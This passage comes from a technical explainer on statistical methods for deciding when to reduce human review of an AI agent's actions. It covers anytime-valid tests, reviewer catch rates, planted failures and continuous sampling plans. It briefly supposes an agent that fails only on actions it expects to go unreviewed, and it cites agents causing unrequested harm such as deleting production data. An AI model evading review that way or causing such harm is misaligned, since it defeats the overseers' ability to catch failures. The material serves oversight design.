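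The best bet depends on how many actions remain before the deadline. If the stake is at 1 with 149 actions left, only betting everything on a clean run can reach 20 in time. *Learning to Bet for Horizon-Aware Anytime-Valid Testing* (2026) studies how a bettor should adapt to a hard deadline. The guarantee holds however the bettor adapts, provided that each bet depends only on what has already happened.

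### A running bound on the failure rate

An owner may want to know the likely failure rate as well as whether the agent has passed. A confidence sequence gives a range for the failure rate and updates that range after each action. At the 95% level, there is at least a 95% chance that every range in the sequence contains the true rate. An ordinary 95% confidence interval gives that assurance only for a single look. Confidence sequences date back at least to Darling and Robbins (1967), according to *On the optimality of coin-betting for mean estimation* (2024).

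To build a confidence sequence, the owner runs a separate bet against every possible failure rate and rules out a rate when the stake on its bet reaches 20. By Ville's inequality, the true rate has at most a 5% chance of ever being ruled out. The table below uses an invented record. Each bet assumes that the agent's true rate is a quarter of the rate being tested, so the bet against 2% assumes 0.5%.

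| Actions | Failures | 95% upper bound, one look only | 95% upper bound, any number of looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 2.35% | 2.88% |
| 400 | 1 | 1.18% | 1.45% |
| 600 | 3 | 1.29% | 1.58% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 1.05% | 1.32% |

Loosening review when the upper bound in the last column falls to 2% is the same test as loosening it when the stake reaches 20. An owner who later decides to require a failure rate below 1.5% can check the same column, with no correction for having changed the limit. If the failure rate is constant, the owner can also keep the lowest bound seen so far, so the 1.45% from action 400 still holds at action 600. Better bets give tighter bounds, and a second set of bets in the opposite direction would give a lower bound on the failure rate, which can show that an agent fails too often.

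### What a pass does not show

The bet is against the claim that the agent's chance of failure has been at least 2% on every action so far. Winning the bet is evidence that the chance was below 2% on some of those actions, but the agent could be worse now.

A long good record can hide a decline. After 1,000 clean actions the stake is almost 4 million. If the failure rate then rises to 2%, the stake takes about five more days, on average, to fall back below 20. An owner who looks on the third day sees a stake still well above 20, and so a pass, even though the agent is already at the unacceptable rate. If the owner loosened review before the rise, later failures don't undo the earlier pass, so the owner needs a separate test of recent actions to detect the decline.

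The guarantee is also easy to misread when failures come in groups. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* correctly points out that a test of this type doesn't assume independent outcomes, but that is only because the claim under test concerns the chance of failure on each action given everything before it. An agent can fail on an average of 2% of its actions and still fall outside that claim. Suppose it works in tasks of ten actions and misreads 2% of its instructions, which ruins all ten actions of those tasks. Once the first action of a task is clean, the other nine are certain to be clean, so betting that they will be clean always wins. A run of 198 clean actions needs only 20 sound tasks in a row, and the agent has a 67% chance of starting with 20 sound tasks. As with the earlier tests, the remedy is to count whole tasks, here by betting once per task.

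### Uses on language models

*Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (2026) notes that software companies already use anytime-valid tests to decide on releases and monitor experiments. The paper extends these tests to agents whose decisions have uncertain effects, such as a coding agent that changes a website to increase user engagement. Three other recent methods apply such tests to language models at different points. Of these, only Conformal Selective Acting directly addresses whether an output can go ahead without being checked first.

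*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a single attempt at a task will succeed. A second model scores each step the agent takes, and the test works as a bet against success. The software multiplies the stake by how many times more likely the scores are in failed attempts than in successful ones, and it raises an alarm or stops the attempt when the stake is high enough. The researchers estimate how likely the scores are in each group from a few hundred earlier attempts with known outcomes. The paper appeared in December 2025 and was on the programme at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.

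The researchers tested E-valuator on six datasets covering mathematics, question answering and chess. On one set of questions, where the target was to flag at most 50% of successful attempts, a threshold on recalibrated scores caught 84% of failing attempts but also flagged 61% of successful ones. E-valuator with the standard limit from Ville's inequality caught 62% of failing attempts and flagged 21% of successful ones. With a limit tuned on earlier attempts, it caught 81% and flagged 48%. On a set of mathematics problems, stopping flagged attempts kept 86% of the agent's original accuracy while generating 81% as much text.

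The guarantee depends on accurate estimates of the patterns. In long chess games, small errors in the estimates accumulated, and the standard version exceeded its false-alarm limit when that limit was low. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, found the same failure on mathematics problems solved by a weak model, at limits of 5% and 10%. They also found that a single well-chosen threshold on the raw score performed about as well and raised its alarms earlier. The worked example avoids these estimation errors because its multipliers depend only on the 2% limit.

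E-valuator limits how often the software interrupts a good attempt, but an owner who loosens review mainly needs to limit how often a bad one gets through. E-valuator could help reviewers decide where to look first, but an attempt that raises no alarm may still be bad.

*Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, November 2026) is about programs that rewrite themselves. In each round, a program proposes several edited versions of itself and keeps one only if it scores better on a fixed set of tasks. To avoid scoring every version on every task, the paper's method, BranchCert, reads the scores in random order and uses confidence sequences to stop once it can identify a good enough version or conclude that there isn't one.

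In the main experiment, the model Qwen3.5-9B rewrote its own instructions in six series of eight rounds, with eight candidates and 3,000 tasks per round. BranchCert read 19.4% of the scores on average and gave no wrong verdict in 384 replays. A common shortcut is to accept the first candidate that beats the current version on three tasks without doing worse on a few control tasks. This accepted an unqualified candidate in 57.8% of replays, and in 77.1% when it used 30 tasks instead of three. BranchCert needs to read the scores in random order. When the researchers read a set of public test scores in a fixed order, one verdict in five was wrong.

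BranchCert's verdicts cover scores on a fixed set of tasks, so they cannot justify less review of live work. But its way of dividing risk between rounds would help an owner who repeatedly fixes and retests an agent. The first round gets about 61% of a total risk of 5%, and round r gets the first round's share divided by r², which keeps the chance of ever passing a bad version below 5% however many rounds there are. In the worked example, the first version of the agent would need 230 clean actions to pass, the second 322, the third 375 and the tenth 534. By comparison, repeating the 460-action test on ten bad versions passes at least one of them 38% of the time.

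*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, May 2026) comes closest to the question of loosening review. Its main example is a hospital's question-answering model whose contract allows no more than 5% of released answers to break rules on dosage, drug conflicts and citations. The software releases an answer if the model's confidence is high enough, and an automatic checker then marks the answer as sound or not. For each of 15 confidence levels, the software bets against the claim that releasing answers at that level would break the 5% limit. It uses the most permissive level whose bet has succeeded and releases nothing until one does.

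Across 480 simulated streams from eight sets of specialist questions, the share of released answers that were bad never exceeded the limit. On one set of medical questions, the model was wrong 31.5% of the time and the limit was 20%. The software released 39.4% of the answers, and 11.4% of those were wrong. It also stayed within the limit in 16 tests with deliberately awkward question orders, although in nine of these it released no answers.

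The limits in those experiments were 5% or higher, and the method would be slow at 2%. Sharing a 5% risk equally among 15 confidence levels alone would raise the clean run in the worked example from 198 actions to 376. Khosravi and Huo also use much smaller bets. By their formula, a level with a 2% limit would need about 15,000 clean answers before its bet succeeded. Their proof also assumes that the model's reliability does not drift too far between scheduled restarts of the test, since a level that passed months ago may no longer be safe.

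The checker is a bigger obstacle for most agents. Khosravi and Huo assume a checker that applies fixed rules and makes no mistakes by its own standard. For an agent that issues refunds or writes to customers, the checker is usually a person, who would still have to look at the outputs, but after release instead of before. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) reduces that work by having language models judge every output and people check a random sample. The human labels correct the models' biases to give a confidence sequence for the quantity the labels measure, such as the share of outputs that are sound. The chance that a person checks an output can depend on the models' verdicts and on everything seen so far, but not on what the person would find.

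## Failures that reviewers miss

The tests so far count interventions as if they were failures, which is right only if reviewers catch every failure and never stop a sound action. In general:

observed intervention rate = catch rate × failure rate + rate of needless interventions

The last term is the share of all reviewed actions that were sound but drew an intervention. Suppose an agent fails on 2% of its actions, and its reviewers catch half of those failures but also stop one in 200 sound actions. The logged intervention rate is then about 1.5%.

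In the same way, imperfect diagnostic tests distort estimates of how common a disease is. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) reviews the usual correction, which solves the equation above for the true rate. In its example, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test, but the corrected estimate was only 2.4%. The standard error was 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate, mainly because the false-positive rate came from just 32 people without HIV.

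An agent's owner can remove most false positives by having a second person check each intervention, which is practical because interventions are few. The failure rate is then the rate of confirmed interventions divided by the catch rate. Missed failures are much harder to find because they are among hundreds of approved actions.

### A study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes a direct measurement of a catch rate. Claude Code is the company's coding agent, and in manual mode it asks the user for permission before running a command. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor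 recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no harm because only the text of the prompt had changed.

The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, in which an automated classifier decides what to block, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed. Another 110 got past both.

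People also blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. In the worked example, a reviewer who checked a day's 200 actions in one sitting would see three-quarters of them after the fiftieth prompt.

Anthropic also reports that in ordinary use, people approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click through permission prompts by reflex. The 97% doesn't prove it, because perfect reviewers would also approve 97% of actions if the agent got 3% wrong. People may also reject a plan because they have changed their minds about what they want. The planted commands are stronger evidence because the right answer was known.

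The approval rate also leaves out actions that users never saw. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. An owner who counts these unseen actions as reviewed and clean will overstate the agent's record.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had opted in to this use of their data. A model graded the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. This agrees with the tester study, but it was not an experiment, and people who approve commands by hand may be doing different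 work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions.

### How far to trust the 13.6%

The testers had little at stake because they weren't working on their own code, and some may have treated the prompts as a formality. Staff who review an agent as their job and must answer for what they approve might do considerably better. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, while many real failures look routine, such as a refund for slightly the wrong amount.

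Anthropic has an interest in the result, since it sells Claude Code and used the study to support making auto mode the default. Its earlier account from March, *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), was more cautious. It reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorised, and it called switching to auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. In a blog post about the August results, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour, but points out that the classifier still let 11% of the commands through.

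A smaller experiment found a higher catch rate for subtler failures. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people completed Python tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks. The instructions had warned that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code. Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 defects (39%). The rate ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, and from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

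Asking reviewers how confident they were would not have helped much in identifying missed defects. In 79% of the tasks with a missed defect, participants rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at four or five out of five. Review time was a better guide, since participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it.

Some failures get through because the reviewer can't see them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command without its effect on the files. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks harmless whatever the script contains. Listing the files about to change in the prompt might fix this, but more diligence from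 the reviewer won't.

### What missed failures do to the tests

Suppose reviewers catch 13.6% of failures and never stop a sound action. An agent that fails on 2% of its actions then has an intervention rate of 0.27%. Its chance of completing the 149-action test without an intervention is (1 − 0.136 × 0.02)^149, or about 67%, though the owner believes it is 5%. Reducing that chance to 5% would require a test of about 1,100 actions without an intervention, or five and a half days of work.

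This applies a figure for clearly dangerous commands to all failures, and nobody has shown that it holds for other kinds. The table therefore covers a range of catch rates.

| Catch rate | 2% agent passes with 0 interventions in 149 | 2% agent passes with up to 4 in 460 | Clean actions needed for a 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.9% | 4.7% | 149 |
| 75% | 11% | 18% | 199 |
| 50% | 22% | 51% | 299 |
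| 25% | 47% | 92% | 598 |
| 13.6% | 67% | 99% | 1,100 |
| 5% | 86% | over 99.9% | 2,995 |

When reviewers catch only 25% of failures, the 2% agent has the same rate of logged failures as a 0.5% agent with perfect reviewers, so it passes just as often. The 460-action test, which was better than the short one when reviewers caught every failure, is now worse. It allows four logged failures, which is far too many when most failures are never logged.

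Anytime-valid tests allow for repeated checks of the results, but they don't correct for failures that reviewers miss. If reviewers catch only 13.6% of failures, an agent that fails on 2% of its actions is certain to pass the betting test eventually, after about 264 actions on average. Reviewers' accuracy also affects how much review remains after a test. In *READY or Not*, lowering the assumed success rate of human review from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases sent to people by 23 percentage points.

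### Planting failures to measure the catch rate

The most direct remedy is to plant known failures among the agent's actions and see how many the reviewers stop. Here is one way to build this into a test of 920 actions:

1. Before the test, someone who isn't a reviewer prepares 100 failures resembling those the agent might commit.
2. The software mixes them into the review queue at random and never carries them out, whatever the reviewer decides.
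3. After the test, the owner counts the planted failures that reviewers caught and calculates a 97.5% lower confidence bound on the catch rate.
4. The owner multiplies this bound by 2% to get the unacceptable rate of confirmed interventions, and allows only as many interventions as keep the false-loosening risk at 2.5% for that rate.

A bad agent can pass in two ways, and the 5% risk is split evenly between them. There is at most a 2.5% chance that the lower bound on the reviewers' catch rate is above the true rate. If it isn't, there is at most a 2.5% chance that an agent with a 2% failure rate passes by luck. The total chance that such an agent passes is therefore at most 5%.

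Suppose reviewers catch 80 of the 100 planted items. The lower bound on their catch rate is 70.8%, so the unacceptable rate of confirmed interventions is 1.42%, and the agent passes if it has at most six confirmed interventions in its 920 real actions. An agent that fails on 0.5% of its actions would pass about 92% of the time. This test performs as well as the original 460-action test, but it takes twice as long and reviewers must also read the 100 planted items.

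If reviewers catch only 60, the bound falls to 49.7% and the allowance falls to three. A good agent would then pass about 70% of the time. If they catch 14, roughly the rate in Anthropic's study, even an agent with no interventions can't pass. Poor reviewing therefore delays good agents instead of letting bad ones through, which gives the owner a reason to improve it.

Dividing by the estimated 80% instead of its lower bound ignores the uncertainty in that estimate. With 20 catches out of 25, the estimate is still 80%, but the lower bound is only 59%. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that most of the standard confidence intervals it considers for a corrected rate ignore this uncertainty. The exception, Rogan and Gladen's interval, performs poorly because it relies on a normal approximation.

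The same adjustment works for the betting test. The owner calculates the bound from a fixed number of planted failures, bets against the adjusted rate, and requires the stake to reach 40 instead of 20. With a bound of 70.8% and a bet on an intervention rate of 0.4%, a perfect agent would need 360 clean actions, compared with 198 before.

### What planted failures change

Airports have long done something similar. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes software that many airports use to project images of fictional bombs, guns and knives onto scans of real luggage. The software gives screeners feedback on their answers and lets employers measure their performance.

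Such tests also affect how well people search. People miss targets more often when the targets are rarer. Studies reviewed in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* found lower detection when targets appeared in 2% of trials than in 50%, and the failure rates in the worked example are 2% or less. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to look for a letter T among Ls when only one display in ten contained a T. Mixing in extra displays that contained a T, and giving feedback after each of these, improved detection in the real displays.

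Reviewers who know that the queue contains planted failures will probably find more real ones, so the measured catch rate holds only while the planting continues. An owner who measures the rate one week and tests the agent the next, with nothing planted, will probably overestimate the share of failures that reviewers catch during the test.

The planted failures also have to resemble the real ones. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, Becker and colleagues found that the benefit for each kind grew with its share of the planted displays. Reviewers who see many planted refund errors may get better at catching refund errors but no better at noticing a message to the wrong customer. If the planted failures are easier to spot than the real ones, the bound based on the measured catch rate will also be too high, and planting more of them won't correct it. Past failures that reviewers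 missed are good ones to plant. An owner who is unsure how common each type of failure is can use the catch rate for the hardest type, though the test will take longer.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting errors, which they call canaries, and suggest that a reviewer who misses one could take a break, change tasks or be retrained. They also warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers may use the data for other purposes, such as performance evaluation.

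### Blind second review

Planted failures cover only the kinds of mistake that somebody thought of. A second reviewer can find others if the review is blind, meaning they don't know what the first reviewer decided.

Comparing the two sets of verdicts also gives a rough catch rate. If the second reviewer finds ten failures and the first had caught eight of them, the first reviewer's estimated catch rate is 80%. This assumes that the reviewers' misses are independent. Usually some failures are hard for everyone, so both reviewers miss them and the estimate is too high. In Anthropic's tester study, for example, the classifier blocked 137 of the 143 commands that people caught, which gives an estimate of 96%, but it blocked only 89% of all the planted commands.

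Real failures are also scarce. A good agent commits between four and five in 920 actions, which is too few for a useful estimate of the catch rate. A second review is therefore better for finding missed failures than for measuring that rate, though the evidence that it helps find them is mixed. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which having two people search reduced the tendency to miss rare targets and another in which it did not.

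Reviewers may also share a blind spot because they have read the same explanation from the agent. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, 2026) gave 50 professional analysts an AI agent to work with. At each of several decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent favoured. The analysts went with the agent's choice on 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments. Neither option was a failure, so the trial doesn't measure how often reviewers catch failures, but it is a good reason to have the second reviewer record a verdict before reading the agent's explanation.

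### Failures that appear later

Some failures can't be seen at the time of review, no matter how many people look. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 695 incidents between people and AI agents. In 152 of them, nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or other people. In one case, an academic outside the firm involved found the errors after publication. The collection can include only incidents that someone eventually discovered.

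In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to annotate where mistakes began in 95 failed runs. The median mistake came 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between a mistake and its visible symptom was 67% of the run's length. In 72% of the runs, something contradicted the mistake before the final failure, but in most of those runs no agent acted on it. A reviewer who sees one action at a time could easily approve the mistake and intervene only after the damage is done.

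To catch these cases, the owner can check approved actions against later outcomes, such as complaints, reversed payments and reopened support tickets. The owner should set a follow-up period before the test, say a week, and count an action as clean only if no failure has appeared by the end of it. Each failure should count against the action that caused it, not the one where the symptom appeared. The follow-up delays the end of any test by a week and still misses harm that nobody reports.

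Without a follow-up period, recent work looks better than older work. Suppose an agent fails on 2% of its actions, reviewers catch half of the failures immediately, and the rest surface exactly a week later. At the end of the second week, the recorded failure rate is 2% for the first week and 1% for the second, although the agent hasn't changed.

### Falling vigilance

Reviewers can produce the same illusion by paying less attention. When people monitor an automated system less than they should and miss its failures as a result, psychologists call it automation-induced complacency. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, it affects experts as well as novices and is more likely when the system is highly reliable. After an agent has worked well for a long time, reviewers therefore tend to check it less carefully, which makes their reviews weaker evidence that it is still working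 well.

If an agent's failure rate stays at 2% while its reviewers' catch rate falls from 80% to 40%, the intervention rate drops from 1.6% to 0.8%, and the agent seems to have halved its failures. Mitchell and colleagues make the same point about override rates, which may fall because people have stopped objecting.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, found that 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents became more likely to approve it. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the share of reviews requesting changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. But the agents received updates during this time, and Yu and colleagues had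 no direct measure of code quality. They consider habituation the likelier explanation but can't rule out that the agents improved.

Planted failures can help tell the two explanations apart. If interventions decline while reviewers catch as many planted failures as before, the agent has probably improved. If reviewers also catch fewer planted failures, they are probably missing more real ones. Planting has to continue throughout, because attention can recover and lapse within hours. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants caught 50% of hidden defects in the task right after a visible failure, but only one in 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that one visible failure won't keep reviewers alert for long.

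If the owner planted no failures, a fresh reviewer can still check a shuffled sample of actions from the first and latest weeks, without seeing dates or earlier verdicts, so that both weeks get the same level of attention. The samples must be large. Even with 1,000 actions from each week, if the failure rate fell from 2% to 1%, a reviewer who catches half of the failures would find about ten in the first week and five in the latest, a difference that chance alone could easily produce.

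## Sampled review that returns to full review after a failure

If an owner stops all review once an agent passes a test, the agent's failure rate could later rise from 0.5% to 2%. Three more failures a day would go through, and the review log would have no record of it. Sampling inspection still provides some evidence because reviewers keep checking a random share of the actions. When they find a failure, they return to checking every action.

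### Dodge's continuous sampling plan

Harold Dodge published the first plan of this kind in 1943. He worked in quality assurance at Bell Laboratories, where, according to ASQ, an association for quality engineers, he and his colleagues also developed the ideas of consumer's and producer's risk. His plan, CSP-1, was for production lines that turn out a steady stream of items instead of separate batches. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, gives its two steps, which for an agent become:

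1. Review every action until i actions in a row are sound.
2. Then review only a random fraction f of the actions. As soon as a reviewer finds a failure, go back to step 1.

Suppose the owner in the worked example sets i at 149 and f at 10%. Step 1 is then the restarting clean-run rule, which takes 965 actions on average for an agent that fails 2% of the time and 222 for one that fails 0.5% of the time. In step 2, each action has an f × p chance of being both sampled and a failure, where p is the failure rate, so the step lasts 1/(fp) actions on average, or 500 for the 2% agent and 2,000 for the 0.5% agent.

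The 2% agent therefore goes through cycles of about 1,465 actions. Reviewers check all 965 in step 1 and 50 of the 500 in step 2, or 69% of the total. For the 0.5% agent they check 422 actions out of 2,222, or 19%. Dividing the reviewed actions in a cycle by all the actions in it gives the general formula for the share reviewed:

F = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i)

The other actions go unreviewed and fail at the agent's usual rate, so unreviewed failures make up p(1 − F) of all actions.

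| True failure rate | Share of actions reviewed | Unreviewed failures as a share of all actions | Unreviewed failures per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11% | 0.09% | 0.2 |
| 0.5% | 19% | 0.41% | 0.8 |
| 1% | 33% | 0.67% | 1.3 |
| 1.4% | 48% | 0.73% | 1.5 |
| 2% | 69% | 0.61% | 1.2 |
| 3% | 91% | 0.26% | 0.5 |
| 5% | 99.6% | 0.02% | 0.04 |

The third column peaks at about 0.73%, when the agent fails 1.4% of the time. Agents that fail less often let fewer failures through, and so do agents that fail more often, because they spend most of their time under full review. Engineers call this peak the average outgoing quality limit. It is a long-run average, but in simulations by Mayureesawan, the formulas for CSP-1 were very good approximations for production runs of 2,000 items or more, which is ten days of the agent's work.

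### Why repeated checking does not break the guarantee

The restarting clean-run rule is a poor test because an agent with a 2% failure rate always passes it eventually, and review then stays reduced until something else brings it back. The same agent also passes repeatedly under CSP-1, but each pass lasts only until a reviewer finds a failure in the sample.

Each spell of sampling also lets through the same number of unreviewed failures on average, whatever the agent's failure rate. At a 10% sampling rate, reviewers see one failure in ten, so an average of nine get through for each one they find. A better agent takes longer to commit them. The long-run rate of unreviewed failures is nine divided by the average length of a cycle, which gives 9/1,465 = 0.61% for the agent with a 2% failure rate and 9/2,222 = 0.41% for the agent with a 0.5% failure rate. This calculation already includes every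 wrong switch, so the owner can check the record after every action without weakening the limit.

This is a limit on average harm, and it can't replace a limit on the chance of a wrong decision. The 460-action test has a 4.7% chance of passing an agent that fails on 2% of its actions, and an agent that passes then commits four unreviewed failures a day. If the owner keeps full review for agents that fail the test, the average across all agents with this failure rate is about 0.2 unreviewed failures a day, compared with 1.2 under CSP-1. The test therefore lets fewer failures through if the agent never changes, but only CSP-1 protects against an agent that gets worse later. An owner can use both by requiring an agent to pass the test before sampling first starts.

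If the failure rate never changes, sampling also costs more than the better of full review and no review, but an owner who doesn't know the rate could choose the worse one. Hryniewicz reports that with a constant rate and costs proportional to the number of checks and failures, the cheapest policy is to inspect everything if the rate is above break-even and nothing if it is below. At the example's invented prices ($1 a check, $100 an uncaught failure), CSP-1 costs $119 a day for the 0.5% agent, against $100 with no review, and $261 for the 2% agent, against $200 with full review. Those extra costs of $19 and $61 a day are well below the $100 and $200 a day that the owner would lose by choosing wrongly between full review and no review.

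### Choosing the sampling rate

Different pairs of i and f can give the same limit. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Single- and Multi-Level Continuous Sampling* (2011), which preserves an old US military standard, lists such pairs. These four all have a limit of 0.79%. The last three columns follow from the formulas above.

| Sampling rate | Clean run required | 0.5% agent: share reviewed | 2% agent: share reviewed | Failures missed for each one found |
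|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 36 | 54% | 67% | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 138 | 18% | 64% | 9 |
| 1 in 25 | 210 | 11% | 74% | 24 |
| 1 in 100 | 330 | 5% | 89% | 99 |

The last plan looks best on long-run averages, since it requires little review of the good agent and keeps the bad one under review most of the time. But it reacts very slowly. If an agent's failure rate rises to 2% while reviewers are checking one action in 100, they will take 25 days on average to find a failure.

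Even reviewing one action in ten can take days to catch a sudden rise in failures. After the failure rate rises to 2%, the chance that reviewers find no failure in the next N actions is (1 − 0.1 × 0.02)^N. This chance is 67% after the first day and takes about 1,500 actions, or seven and a half days, to fall to 5%. Dodge proposed choosing f by setting a limit on this chance. An owner who worries mainly about sudden changes should do the same, then choose i to meet their long-run limit. With f at 10%, a long-run limit of 0.53% requires a run of 207 actions without a failure, and reviewers would check 24% of the good agent's actions and 88% of the bad one's.

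Settings taken from factory inspection can be badly wrong for reviewing agents. An example in the US military standard *MIL-STD-1916* sets i at 116 and f at 1 in 48 for checking that stamped metal parts have a spot weld. With these settings, reviewers would check only 18% of the actions of an agent that fails on 2% of them, and the limit on unreviewed failures would be about 1.8%.

### What the guarantee depends on

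The sample has to be random. Hryniewicz lists three acceptable methods: selecting each item with probability f, taking one at random from each group of 1/f items, or taking every (1/f)th item. ASTM advises against a rigid pattern, which is the safer advice for agents. If every task has ten actions and the refund always comes last, a reviewer who checks every tenth action will see either all of the refunds or none. The software should also draw the sample only after the agent has proposed its action. Otherwise, an agent that behaves differently when a person is about to look could fail only on unreviewed actions, and no failure would ever trigger full review.

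Reviewers must also catch and correct the failures they see. If they catch only half, the agent that fails on 2% of its actions gets less review, and half of its reviewed failures go through. Uncaught failures then make up about 1.7% of all actions instead of 0.61%. To guard against this, ASTM's practice has a second inspector recheck a sample of the items that the screening crew passes during full inspection. If the second inspector finds a defect, the crew's count goes back to zero and the supplier must make the crew's work more effective.

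The 0.73% limit also assumes that the process is "in statistical control". *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control* (Derman, Johns and Lieberman, 1959) defines this as a constant probability of a defect, with each item independent of the others. Agents often won't meet this condition. *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan* (Lieberman, 1953) proves that CSP-1 still guarantees a limit without it, but a higher one. That limit is (1/f − 1)/(1/f + i), which for this plan is 9/159, or 5.7%.

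The 5.7% comes from the worst case, in which the agent makes no mistakes during full review and then fails on every action once sampling begins. Full review lasts 149 actions and sampling lasts ten on average, nine of them unreviewed failures, so 9 of every 159 actions are failures that no one reviews. Hryniewicz notes that critics consider this limit unrealistic because it assumes a process run by an all-knowing "evil demon" who tries to outsmart the inspector.

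Hryniewicz credits Hillier with a more realistic case, in which a process runs well and then suddenly gets worse. Hillier's formula gives the maximum expected number of failures beyond what the long-run limit allows. For this plan, that maximum is between eight and nine, however bad the agent becomes. That many extra failures may be tolerable for misfiled support tickets but not for payments.

An owner who doesn't trust the agent to be stable can use a plan that Wald and Wolfowitz proposed in 1945, now called WSP-1. Suppose the owner divides the work into blocks of 1,230 actions, about six days each, and has reviewers check one random action in every ten. After the first failure they find, they review the rest of the block in full. Whatever pattern the agent's failures follow, on average at most nine per block go through unreviewed, or again 0.73% of actions. One drawback is that reviewers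 check more of a good agent's work. If the agent fails on 0.5% of actions, they check 33% of its actions instead of 19%. Another is that each block starts with sampling, even if the agent did badly in the last one.

### Variants of the plan

Hryniewicz calls the switching rule the weakest point of CSP-1, because a single failure in the sample brings back full inspection and the frequent switching is hard to organise. An agent with a 0.5% failure rate would go back to full review about every ten days. Dodge and Mary Torrey's CSP-2 (1951) continues sampling after one failure and returns to full inspection only if another turns up within the next k sampled items, where k is usually equal to i. Their CSP-3, which would suit agents whose failures come in groups, also checks the next four items after the first failure in case the process has suddenly broken down.

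Other plans reduce sampling further as the good record grows. In the three-level CSP-T, the sampling rate falls from f to f/2 and then f/4 after further clean runs, and any failure brings back full inspection. A plan like this is appealing for an agent with months of good work behind it, but it must have a minimum sampling rate. Hryniewicz considers a plan of this type in which the rate keeps falling by the same factor indefinitely, and gives the failure rate below which an agent would end up with almost no review. With f at 10% and i at 149, that failure rate is 1.5%.

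A plan by the Russian statistician Belyaev changes step 1. After a failure during full review, the agent must complete the clean actions it still had left plus another 149. If it fails on more than one action in 149, the number left tends to grow. An agent that fails on 2% of actions has only about a 6% chance of ever leaving a given period of full review, close to the false-loosening risk of the tests in earlier sections. An agent that fails on 0.5% of actions always leaves, after 584 actions on average.

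The table compares the plans for i = 149 and a starting sampling rate of 10%:

| Plan | 0.5% agent: share reviewed | 2% agent: share reviewed | Highest long-run rate of unreviewed failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSP-1 | 19% | 69% | 0.73% |
| CSP-2 | 13% | 54% | 0.98% |
| CSP-T | 10% | 68% | 0.79% |
| Belyaev | 30% | 100% | 0.35% |

CSP-T halves the review of good agents while barely changing the review of bad ones. Its weakness is again that it responds slowly, because at its lowest sampling rate of 2.5%, an average of 39 failures go through for each one that reviewers find. Belyaev's plan looks best for an owner who mainly fears a bad agent and can accept the extra review of good ones.

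Bourke's CSP-CUSUM (2002) replaces the clean run with a running score like the one in Wald's sequential probability ratio test, except that it never falls below zero. Hryniewicz reports that this plan switches back to full inspection much less often than CSP-1 or CSP-2 for the same limit on outgoing failures. Hryniewicz recommends a truncated version of Wald's test for the full-inspection phase.

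### Inspecting work in lots

Where work comes in batches, or lots, inspectors usually check a sample from each lot and accept or reject the whole lot. The main international standard for this is ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), also known as ISO 2859-1, which covers records and administrative procedures as well as goods. Its switching rules make inspection stricter or looser depending on recent results. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* sets them out:

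| Current inspection | Result | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 lots rejected out of 5 or fewer in a row | Tightened |
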